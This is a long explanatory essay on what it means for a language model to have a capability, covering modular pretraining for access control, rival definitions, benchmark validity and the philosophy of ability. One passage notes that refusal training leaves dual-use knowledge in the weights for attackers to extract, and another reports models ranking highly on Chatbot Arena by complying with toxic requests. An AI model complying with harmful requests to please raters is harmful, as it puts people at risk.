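# What it means for a language model to have a capability, and what a capability profile is

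## The definition and its three parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability of a large language model as the ability to perform a particular type of task, such as adding two-digit numbers, translating French into English or finding security holes in a program. It defines a capability profile as a collection of capabilities. Most of the researchers work at the technology company AE Studio, and they did the research with the AI developer Anthropic. The three parts of the definition are a type of task, an ability and a collection.

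### Language models, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine the probabilities.

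Developers set the weights in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining works by lowering a number called the loss. The usual kind, cross-entropy loss, is the average over a text of T tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

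L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the right token gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A low loss on virology papers the model never saw in training means the model predicts virology text well, but it may not be able to do what a virologist would ask of it.

Fine-tuning is additional training, usually on a much smaller dataset, that adapts a pretrained model to some purpose. A prompt is the input a user or tester gives the model. A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Its result is most often the percentage of tasks the model got right.

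### The problem behind the definition

Roland and colleagues needed a word for something smaller than a whole model. Some knowledge is dual-use. Much of the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines also helps in making biological weapons, and the skills that protect a computer network can also be used to attack it. A developer would therefore like to give different users models that can do different things. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of one version that can discuss advanced virology, for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and another that cannot.

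The usual safeguards do not achieve this. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a determined attacker may be able to extract it. Developers also vet users and restrict who may use which model. Roland and colleagues point out that this controls access only to whole models, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker across the board. They prefer the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which each user holds only the permissions that the work requires. For a language model, the permissions would be capabilities, and a profile is the set of capabilities that one deployment gets. The most direct way to produce profiles is to train a separate model for each, with the unwanted data filtered out, but N profiles then require N training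 runs. Roland and colleagues propose a training method that produces many profiles in one run. With four restricted domains, each on or off, there are 2⁴ = 16 profiles.

Roland and colleagues call this definition informal, probably because their experiments do not rely on giving the models tasks. Instead, they represent each capability by a dataset, numbered from 1 to N, where dataset 1 is general text. A profile is then a set S ⊆ {1, …, N} that always contains 1, and the aim is a model with low loss on the datasets in S and high loss on the others. They use low loss on a dataset in place of "the ability to perform a type of task" because loss strongly predicts performance on later tasks, though they grant that it may not give a complete picture. There is a sizable gap between this measure and the informal definition, which describes what a developer cares about. Virology, for instance, is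 a field of knowledge, and someone would still have to say which tasks belong to it.

The idea is older than this wording. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe researchers as already holding the implicit view that a model has a capability if it performs well on tasks of a particular type. They cite Shevlane and colleagues' *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) as an example. They consider this view too loose for safety work, where a developer may have to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. That could mean the capability is wholly absent, or that it is partly present but fails under some conditions. As evidence that the looseness does harm, they cite research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes. Groups that tested models on different samples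 disagreed about whether the models had this ability.

### Three other short definitions

In *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities*, written for developers who build software around language models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) say a system has a capability if it can carry out some category of tasks effectively "or exhibit a specific type of behavior". The first half is close to the definition above but adds a standard of quality with the word "effectively". The second half is much broader and includes writing in a particular style or producing output in a fixed format that another program can read. A developer can get that format by fine-tuning the model, by asking for it in the prompt, or by constrained decoding, in which software gives the lowest probability to any token that would break the format. Constrained decoding doesn't change the model's weights,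 so the capability here belongs to the finished product as much as to the model.

That breadth suits a software engineer, who wants the product to behave in a certain way and can choose the means, but it suits access control badly. Refusing to discuss weapons is a specific type of behaviour, so under this definition a model that learns to refuse has gained a capability. Roland and colleagues object that refusal training changes the model's behaviour without removing its ability to do the harmful task. Stating that objection requires separate words for what a model can do and what it tends to do.

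*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) departs further, using a definition from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests. It defines a capability as a "latent, monotonic property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks". Latent means that testers infer the property from results because they can't observe it directly. Monotonic means that having more of it never lowers the chance of success. Roland and colleagues' definition concerns whether a model can do a given type of task, whereas this one concerns an underlying property that explains its successes. Such a property may serve many types of task, and a single task may draw on several properties, as when a word problem about adding prices requires both reading and arithmetic.

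This definition is attractive because a property that explains a model's success would also show why it fails and help predict how it will do on new questions. A benchmark percentage gives little idea of either, and it depends on the mix of questions in the benchmark. But under this definition, a capability is a hypothesis that the evidence may refute. If no single property accounts for how a model does across a group of tasks, then no single capability explains its results, however many of the tasks it gets right. The looser definition can't be refuted this way, since a type of task can be as narrow or odd as one likes.

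The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses more ordinary language, defining capabilities as the tasks or functions that a human, an AI system or anything else can perform, "and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentioned competence but not conditions. The addition is consistent with the 2026 edition's account that, between the two editions, improvements came increasingly from further training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. A model may solve a problem when it has time to work through it step by step, but get it wrong when it has to answer at once. Under the 2026 definition, a claim that a model can do something is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

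Of the four definitions, only the glossary entry mentions conditions. In the glossary and in psychometrics, a system can have more or less of a capability. Roland and colleagues' wording suggests a plain yes or no, which makes sense if the purpose is to decide who gets what.

### Two-digit addition

Even two-digit addition shows how much the definition leaves open. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums, each with one right answer. Current models do these easily, but suppose a small model has learned to add column by column without ever carrying a one from the units to the tens. It correctly answers 57 to 23 + 34, but it answers 52 to 27 + 35, which should be 62. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 55 need no carrying, so the model gets 4,455 of the 8,100 sums right, or 55%.

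A model's score depends on which sums are taken to make up the type. A model that never carries will get a perfect score if the tester happens to draw only sums like 23 + 34, and zero if the tester draws only sums like 27 + 35. Both tests can be called "two-digit addition". It is also unclear what counts as one of the 8,100 sums, because the same problem can be written as "twenty-three plus thirty-four" or posed as a question about the price of two books. Anwar and colleagues suggest specifying the inputs exactly. They write f|_A ≈ g, meaning that the model f behaves approximately like the function g on the set of inputs A. If g is addition, the model that never carries has the capability on the sums without carrying and lacks it on the full set. This removes the ambiguity, though somebody still has to choose A and say why its members belong together. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for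 Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes grouping test items by the conditions and operations they share, regardless of which benchmark they came from. Sums with and without carrying could then fall into different groups even if they are in the same test.

"Ability" has to mean more than having succeeded once. The answers to the 8,100 sums run from 20 to 198, which makes 179 possible answers, and a program that picks one of them at random will on average get about 45 sums right. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a rule that excludes such luck. For a set of questions q, a set of prompts p and a scoring rule m, a model has the capability if its average score clears a baseline τ,

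E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ,

and if the score stays significantly above that baseline under small changes of wording. The verdict then depends on the baseline. If τ is the score of a random guesser, a model that never carries can add two-digit numbers, since 55% is far above 0.6%. If τ is 90%, it cannot.

Software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model can get 27 + 35 right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a problem as within a model's reach only if the probability of success exceeds some fixed margin. A claim that a model can't solve a problem needs a margin too, because a model that fails all 128 of its attempts could still, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%.

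A low score also does not always mean that the ability is missing. A model trained by its developer to refuse all arithmetic would score zero, yet most people would hesitate to say that it cannot add. Several definitions try to account for this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) provisionally calls a model capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Anwar and colleagues give a third option based on the model's circuits, which are parts of its network that carry out particular computations. On this definition, a model can add if one of its circuits performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. These definitions can give different results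 for the same model. For example, a model with an adding circuit that no short fine-tuning brings into use would have the capability by the third definition but not by the second.

Once the type and the ability are settled, the profile can still be either a set or a list of levels. In a set, two-digit addition is either included or not, so scores of 55% and 100% are recorded the same way unless the threshold falls between them. A list of levels shows the difference. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability profile" in this second sense, for a model's benchmark results across a chosen framework of abilities or skills. The framework determines how detailed the profile is. Leading frameworks of human cognition have about ten to twenty top-level categories, while one European catalogue of professional skills has about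 14,000 entries. With only ten or twenty categories, two-digit addition would fall under something like reasoning. It also has no entry of its own in Roland and colleagues' work on real data, where the separate entries are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and general text covers the rest.

A collection can also count the same capability twice. A model that adds three-digit numbers reliably will almost always add two-digit numbers too, so a profile with an entry for each makes the model look more versatile than it is. Anwar and colleagues warn that this can happen when two benchmarks draw on the same underlying capability. One remedy, which they also take from psychometrics, is to collect the scores of many models and extract the few factors that account for most of the differences between them. This shortens the list and removes most duplicates,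 but a factor found this way may not match anything a person would recognise as a capability.

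## What makes many tasks one type of task

### Tasks and success conditions

A model that never carries can score 55%, 100% or 0% on "two-digit addition", depending on which sums the tester picks. To decide which sums count as two-digit addition, we first need to define a task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* describes a task as a particular specification of a problem, usually a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs or actions. Two-digit addition maps the pair (23, 34) to 57. But most tasks accept more than one output for the same input. A French sentence has many good English translations, and thousands of different programs will sort a list. A task T is therefore better defined as mapping each input x to a set T(x) of acceptable outputs. For a task like writing a poem, nobody can list that set in advance, so a judge has to decide whether each output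 is acceptable.

A task instance is one input with its acceptable outputs. A task type is a class of instances that share a goal and a success condition, which is the rule that decides whether an output y counts:

s(x, y) = 1 if y ∈ T(x), and 0 otherwise.

A common success condition is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it agrees with a reference answer character for character. If the reference answer to 23 + 34 is "57", then "fifty-seven" is marked wrong. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On four benchmarks that use exact match to compare freely written answers with a label, the mean rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.25, against 0.74 on ten others. (A value of 1 means that the models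 come out in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.) This is probably because HELM's prompts contained worked examples, which show a model the expected format, while the newer prompts did not. Only three models appear in both sets, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that these four benchmarks partly test whether a model answers in the right form.

Philosophers who write about model capabilities use the term "operationalisation construct" for a way to generate test cases together with a success condition for each. In their example, testers want to know whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The natural test is to collect some vases of both kinds, ask Kevin about each one and compare his verdicts with what the testers already know. Each vase is then a query. But the testers could also ask Kevin to list the features that distinguish forgeries,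 and he might do badly at this even if he is excellent at recognising them. Or they could use vases from the earlier Yuan dynasty. His success with those would be evidence that he can judge Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

So the claim that Kevin can spot forgeries has no definite test until somebody chooses a construct, and the result is evidence for or against the claim only as far as the construct resembles the ability. The same holds for models. A query also becomes an input only once the tester chooses its wording, and that choice is one of the background conditions of the test.

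### The problem of grain

The instance 23 + 34 belongs to many types. It is this particular sum, a sum without carrying, a two-digit sum, a piece of arithmetic and an instruction to follow. A model can have the capability for one of these types and lack it for another. Suppose a model gets the following invented scores when the prompt asks for only the total, as a number.

| Type | Success condition | Score |
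|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | Right total | 98% |
| Eight-digit sums | Right total | 12% |
| Two- and eight-digit sums, half of each | Right total | 55% |
| Two- and eight-digit sums, each sum equally likely | Right total | 12% |
| Two- and eight-digit sums, half of each | A number and no other text | 99% |

If two-digit sums make up a share w of the test and eight-digit sums make up the rest, the model's score for right totals is 0.98w + 0.12(1 − w). With half of each, that is 55%. Giving every sum the same chance, which may seem more neutral, lowers the score to 12%, because there are 8.1 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers and only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so two-digit sums almost never come up. For the model to reach 90%, about 91% of the test would have to be two-digit sums. Defining a type for testing therefore requires deciding how much each kind of member counts, as well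 as listing the members.

The last row of the table has the same instances as the third row but a different success condition. If the model answers an eight-digit sum with a wrong number and nothing else, it fails at addition but succeeds at following the format instruction. A tester therefore needs to know the success condition, as well as the input and output, to judge whether the model succeeded.

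Whether short and long sums are one type of task may depend on whether the model does the same thing in both cases. A model that adds column by column, with an independent 1% chance of error in each column, would get about 0.99² = 98% of two-digit sums and 0.99⁸ = 92% of eight-digit sums. For that model, addition is a sensible single type, with longer sums a little harder. The model in the table also scores 98% on short sums but only 12% on long ones, so it may have memorized the short sums. A single type covering both lengths would describe this model badly. The best way to divide tasks into types may therefore differ from model to model, which makes it harder to compare models on a common list of capabilities.

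### Boundaries by subject and by mental demand

People often group tasks by subject, as Roland and colleagues do with virology and their other restricted domains. Journals, archives and university departments have already done much of this sorting, and the boundaries between subjects often match decisions about who should have access to what. But tasks within a subject can have little in common. Recalling the name of a virus, reading a table of infection rates and planning an experiment are all virology, yet a model might do well at the first and badly at the others. Reading a table is also much the same task in economics as in virology. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues treated topics such as "Alien Encounters" as capabilities. Topics are a workable way to divide text, but stories about aliens and stories about pirates hardly involve different types of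 task.

The alternative is to group tasks by the mental abilities they require. The most detailed recent attempt, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026), divides the capabilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills. The team began with concepts that recur in textbooks of cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature for how psychologists define and test each one. The team merged concepts that served the same function and dropped those with no counterpart in a model's behaviour, such as fine motor control.

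The domains form three layers:

- Primitive: perception, attention and memory.
- Constructed: the literal meaning of language, its meaning in context, reasoning, emotion, and theory of mind.
- Integrative: metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking), social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

Fang and colleagues assign a capability to a layer based on how early it appears in human development and whether other capabilities build on it. When these criteria conflict, they give more weight to the second. They stress that the layers are hypotheses about models and that a model need not work the way a person does.

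Any scheme of this kind has to deal with overlap, since one task usually makes several demands. Fang and colleagues may label a research paper with several domains. Each label is strong if the paper studies that capability directly, with its own test or experiment, and weak if the capability only plays a supporting part. Each of the 91 subskills, however, has exactly one parent domain. They also exclude matches that are only in vocabulary, because "attention" and "memory" are also engineering terms for parts of a model or a computer.

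They applied the scheme to 15,934 papers on language models from four large conferences. Three language models labelled every paper, and a fourth settled cases where the three disagreed too much. Two cognitive scientists also independently labelled a sample of 50 papers to test how clear the categories were. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for such abstract categories, but the two experts still put a fair number of papers under different capabilities while following the same rules.

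The rules also leave some overlap between categories. "Perspective taking" is a subskill of theory of mind, while "other-perspective inference" is a subskill of social reasoning, and their definitions are hard to tell apart. Theory of mind and social reasoning appeared together as strong labels in only 62 papers, but that is 30.84 times as many as expected if the labels were independent. Some of this must reflect real links between the topics, but some may come from having two names for nearly the same thing.

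None of the 91 subskills in this scheme is arithmetic, so it is unclear where two-digit addition belongs. Applying the rules of addition looks like deductive reasoning, and remembering the carried 1 looks like working memory. Virology isn't on the list either. Developers would get little help from a list of mental demands if they want to keep virology from most users, or from a list of subjects if they want to know why a model fails at long sums.

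### EvalTree: boundaries from data

A researcher can derive the categories from the test items instead of starting with a ready-made list. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a four-step program that turns any benchmark into a tree of capabilities, with broad ones at the root and narrow ones at the tips.

1. A language model reads each item together with its solution and writes a short phrase for the skill it requires, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The phrase must leave out the details of the particular question.
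2. A second model turns each phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program groups the items by their embeddings with an algorithm called K-means, which puts each item with the nearest of several centres. It tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the division in which items lie closest to their own group and furthest from the others. Each group becomes a branch, and the program divides every branch again in the same way, down to single items.
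4. Working back up from the tips, a language model summarises the phrases below each branching point into one description.

The result is a nested set of task types, each with a name and a list of items. The program can then compute a model's accuracy on each type. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, a single score would not show that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometric relationships that require trigonometry.

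The tree also helps decide how broad a type of task should be. To list a model's weaknesses, the program starts at the root and looks for points where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It accepts such a point only if every sufficiently large branch directly beneath it is also significantly below the threshold. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that does poorly at algebra overall because it fails at abstract algebra, although it handles the four basic operations well. Algebra would be too broad a description of this weakness, so the program looks further down the tree. For the model with the invented scores, the same rule would report eight-digit addition rather than addition as a whole, provided the tree had a separate branch for eight-digit addition.

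To test whether these types are useful, Zeng and colleagues first simulated the results of a model with ten weaknesses they had chosen. EvalTree recovered these weaknesses more accurately than two rival methods for most list lengths. One weakness was in using Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. EvalTree identified these formulas specifically, while a method with a single flat list of 20 capabilities identified only solving equations in general. The researchers then generated new training problems for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Problems targeting the weaknesses EvalTree had found raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as problems based on a general description of the benchmark.

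This is good evidence that the fine types are useful for training. But EvalTree groups items by how a language model describes the skill each one requires, and does not look at whether the models that solve one item also tend to solve the others in its group. The tree also gives each item only one place, even if the item requires both reading and arithmetic. And because the phrases describing the skills must leave out the details of the question, 23 + 34 and a sum of two eight-digit numbers could easily get the same phrase and end up side by side.

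### Benchmarks and the capabilities in their names

However we define a type of task, a benchmark contains only a sample of those tasks. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They say a good test needs construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define this in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

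There are several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A test of addition has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the capability, including carrying. It has ecological validity if its sums resemble those people will give the model, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of addition, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores from tests of something else.

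A benchmark may not measure exactly what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the same kind of problem with large, untidy numbers. Another example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its makers present as useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but a less clearly valid test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands, an idea that other researchers have developed into 18 demand scales.

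Bean and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to find out how common such gaps are. They began with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

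Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases, the benchmark measured a composite of several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale like Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, it suggests that for about half of published benchmarks, readers have little more than the name to tell them which capability a score concerns.

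Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" identify different capabilities. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not, and across the capability benchmarks, rankings correlated about as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label, except for summarisation. The researchers also tested whether they could better predict a model's answers to single questions by giving it a separate ability level for each of two benchmarks instead of one shared level. For pairs of reasoning benchmarks, separate levels improved the prediction by 0.016, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, the improvement was only 0.011. The method can detect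 a difference where there is one, since the improvement was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

Whether two benchmarks scored answers the same way (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

The names of some benchmarks describe poorly what they measure. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The only correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than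 with other benchmarks of bias.

These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are one capability. Desai and colleagues did not separate out general ability, which may raise a model's scores on almost everything. Children's height and vocabulary are also correlated, because both increase with age, but they are different traits. Correlations between models also depend on how developers train them. If developers always increase text and computing power together, knowledge and reasoning will grow together, but a developer who withheld some of the text could still make one improve more than the other. The study does give reason not to treat a benchmark's name as evidence that it measures something distinct.

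A success condition can also differ from what the name of a task type suggests. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from its data and ranked 64 models at each point in the tree. At a point named for inclusive and ethical communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests there were toxic. Success meant pleasing the voters, who tended to prefer a model that complied to one that refused.

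### Drawing a type to suit a purpose

One reply to these difficulties is that there is no single right way to group tasks into types, and that nobody needs one. A hospital, a software company and a regulator ask different questions, so each can group tasks to suit its purpose. Much of this seems right. Virology is a useful type for Roland and colleagues because it matches a decision about access, even though its tasks make many different mental demands. Vieta's formulas are a useful type for someone choosing what to train next. It is hard to see why one of these groupings would be correct and the other a mistake.

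But a purpose can't make every grouping informative. If someone defined a type as "the questions that this model answers correctly", the model would have the capability by definition, at 100%, and its score wouldn't help anyone predict whether it will answer the next question correctly. A tester must therefore be able to decide whether an instance belongs to the type without knowing how the model did on it. EvalTree meets this requirement when it builds the tree, because it uses only the items and their solutions. It then uses the model's results to identify weaknesses, and among many branches a few will look weak by chance. To check for this, Zeng and colleagues sorted new problems into the finished tree. Accuracy on the problems in the weak branches was generally below the threshold, as expected if the weaknesses were real. A type that passes this kind of check lets people predict how the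 model will do on instances nobody has tried yet, which is usually why they want to know about a capability.

The choice of type also depends on whose purpose it serves. A biology test might have 1,000 questions, of which 50 concern a dangerous procedure. A model that gets all 50 right and 30% of the rest scores 33.5%, which looks poor. A developer who wants to report that the model lacks dangerous capabilities has a reason to treat all of biology as one type, and "biology" is an ordinary type to use. Bean and colleagues recommend stating the scope of a capability precisely and measuring its parts separately, which would reveal the perfect score on the 50 questions. People who rely on a claim that a model can't do something dangerous have good reason to define the type themselves, before the developer runs the test.

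## What "ability" requires beyond success on a test

A tester who has chosen a task type and a success condition still has to decide which results would show that a model has the ability. One right answer isn't enough, and both high and low scores can mislead. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin, the philosophers behind the example of Kevin and the Ming vases, go through the tempting answers and use the failure of each to build a better one.

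### Luck and reliability

In everyday English, a single success is sometimes enough to say that someone "was able to" do something. "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", an example from Boylan and Schultheis's *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, implies on one common reading that Luc did lift it. Similarly, a report that a model "was able to" prove a theorem often means that it did so once. A claim about a capability covers more, including theorems nobody has given the model yet.

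Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary model called UNIFORM to show why one success isn't enough to establish that a model has an ability. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability that it writes a particular proof 100 tokens long is 50,000⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. That is tiny but above zero, as is the probability of every other text. If one possible success were enough, UNIFORM could do anything that any language model can do. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar point in 1975 about a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it.

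Ability therefore requires reliable success across a range of queries. How reliable the success must be depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that for something like producing hate speech, people may worry if a model does it in any situation. Reliability can't simply mean a high benchmark score, because most capabilities have no benchmark and some may never get one. For example, a model could have or lack the capability to write beautiful poetry or organise one particular person's calendar, even if no benchmark tests for it.

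### Competence and performance

A person can have an ability and still fail a test of it because of the conditions. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when the lights are dimmed, even if he then misses some. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what a person does with it on a particular occasion. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction, but they often don't. For example, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

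The textbook gives two examples from theory of mind. A child may fail a test about another person's false belief because she doesn't understand the tester's wording. A base model, which has had pretraining but no training in conversation, may fail the same test because it can't answer in the required format. It may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the other possible continuations.

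Language models were long notorious for failing to count the letter r in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) traces this failure to the way software splits the text. The model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. The failure is then closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count. Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls the mistake of always attributing failure to a missing competence "auxiliary oversight". In tests of grammar, for instance, a tester can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to that sentence and to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Only the question requires the model to know grammatical terms and give a verdict in words.

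An experiment can sometimes separate the causes of a failure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), several copies of a model had to request information from one another, share what they had and submit finished work. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini cooperated poorly. When software did the sharing for them, all three reached more than 90% of the best possible result, so most of their earlier shortfall came from failing to share information.

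If a tester may blame every failure on the conditions, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related question of whether it is fair for researchers to excuse people's slips as mere performance while counting the same slips against models. Holding both to the same standard would help, but testers also need evidence for each excuse. The excuse for "strawberry" is good if the model counts correctly once the tester separates the letters with spaces, and much weaker if it still fails.

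These cases suggest that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe most people who build and test models already think this way. This view explains why a better prompt can raise a model's score without giving it a new ability, since the weights stay the same.

### Right answers by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin's objection to this view starts from the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows instructions will correctly answer 57 every time, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. Of the 8,100 two-digit sums, 38 total 57, and the model would score 100% on a test made up of those. A prompt could also list the answers to all 8,100 sums, and the model would then succeed across the whole task type by looking them up. The view allows such a prompt because "some set of background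 conditions" places no limit on what the prompt may contain.

Memorisation has the same effect without any help from the prompt. Kevin could name every forgery if he had already seen the same vases with their labels on. Language models train on so much of the internet that test items often end up in the training text, which researchers call contamination. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had memorised much of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. A tester can look for memorisation by giving the model part of an item and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Outsiders may have only indirect checks like this one when the developer keeps the training text secret.

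A model can also do well on a test by using a shortcut. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored well on the standard benchmarks, largely because three crude rules of thumb happened to give the right answers there. One rule accepted a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premise, so "the cat chased the dog" would follow from "the dog chased the cat". BERT's performance dropped when they wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers.

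Later models have shown subtler versions of the problem. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly until researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. They also report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable. Newer models that reason step by step do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is.

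A model that uses shortcuts can still have the ability. Research that van Duijn and colleagues cite found that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each handle a narrow pattern of numbers. If these rules together gave the right total for every pair of two-digit numbers, the model would be able to add two-digit numbers, though by an unusual method. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin has a trick that gives the right verdict on all vases, he can detect forgeries by using it. A success achieved through a shortcut is a coincidence only if the shortcut would give the wrong answer in some possible case of the task.

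### Philosophers on "can"

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin borrow an idea from the philosophy of human action. G. E. Moore proposed in *Ethics* (1912) that a person could have done something, in the sense that matters for free will, if she would have done it had she chosen to. Later philosophers mostly preferred "try" to "choose", partly because people do many things without choosing beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the resulting conditional analysis in this form:

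S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

This fits many cases. It explains why a swimmer sitting on the beach can swim and why a beginner at darts can't hit the bullseye.

J. L. Austin attacked the analysis in the lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956, reprinted in *Philosophical Papers*, 1961). A good golfer may miss a short putt that she was able to hole. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried. One reply is that she has the general ability to hole such putts but lacked the specific ability on that occasion. Another is to loosen the condition. Romy Jaster's version (2020) requires only that the person succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. This is the reliability condition again, which the definition for models will also need.

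Keith Lehrer (1968) objected with the opposite case, in which the conditional is true but the person lacks the ability. A man is offered a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so he can't take one. Roderick Chisholm had raised much the same problem, and in 1967 he suggested adding the condition that nothing makes it causally impossible for the person to try. This condition is weak, because someone with a one in ten thousand chance of trying would meet it.

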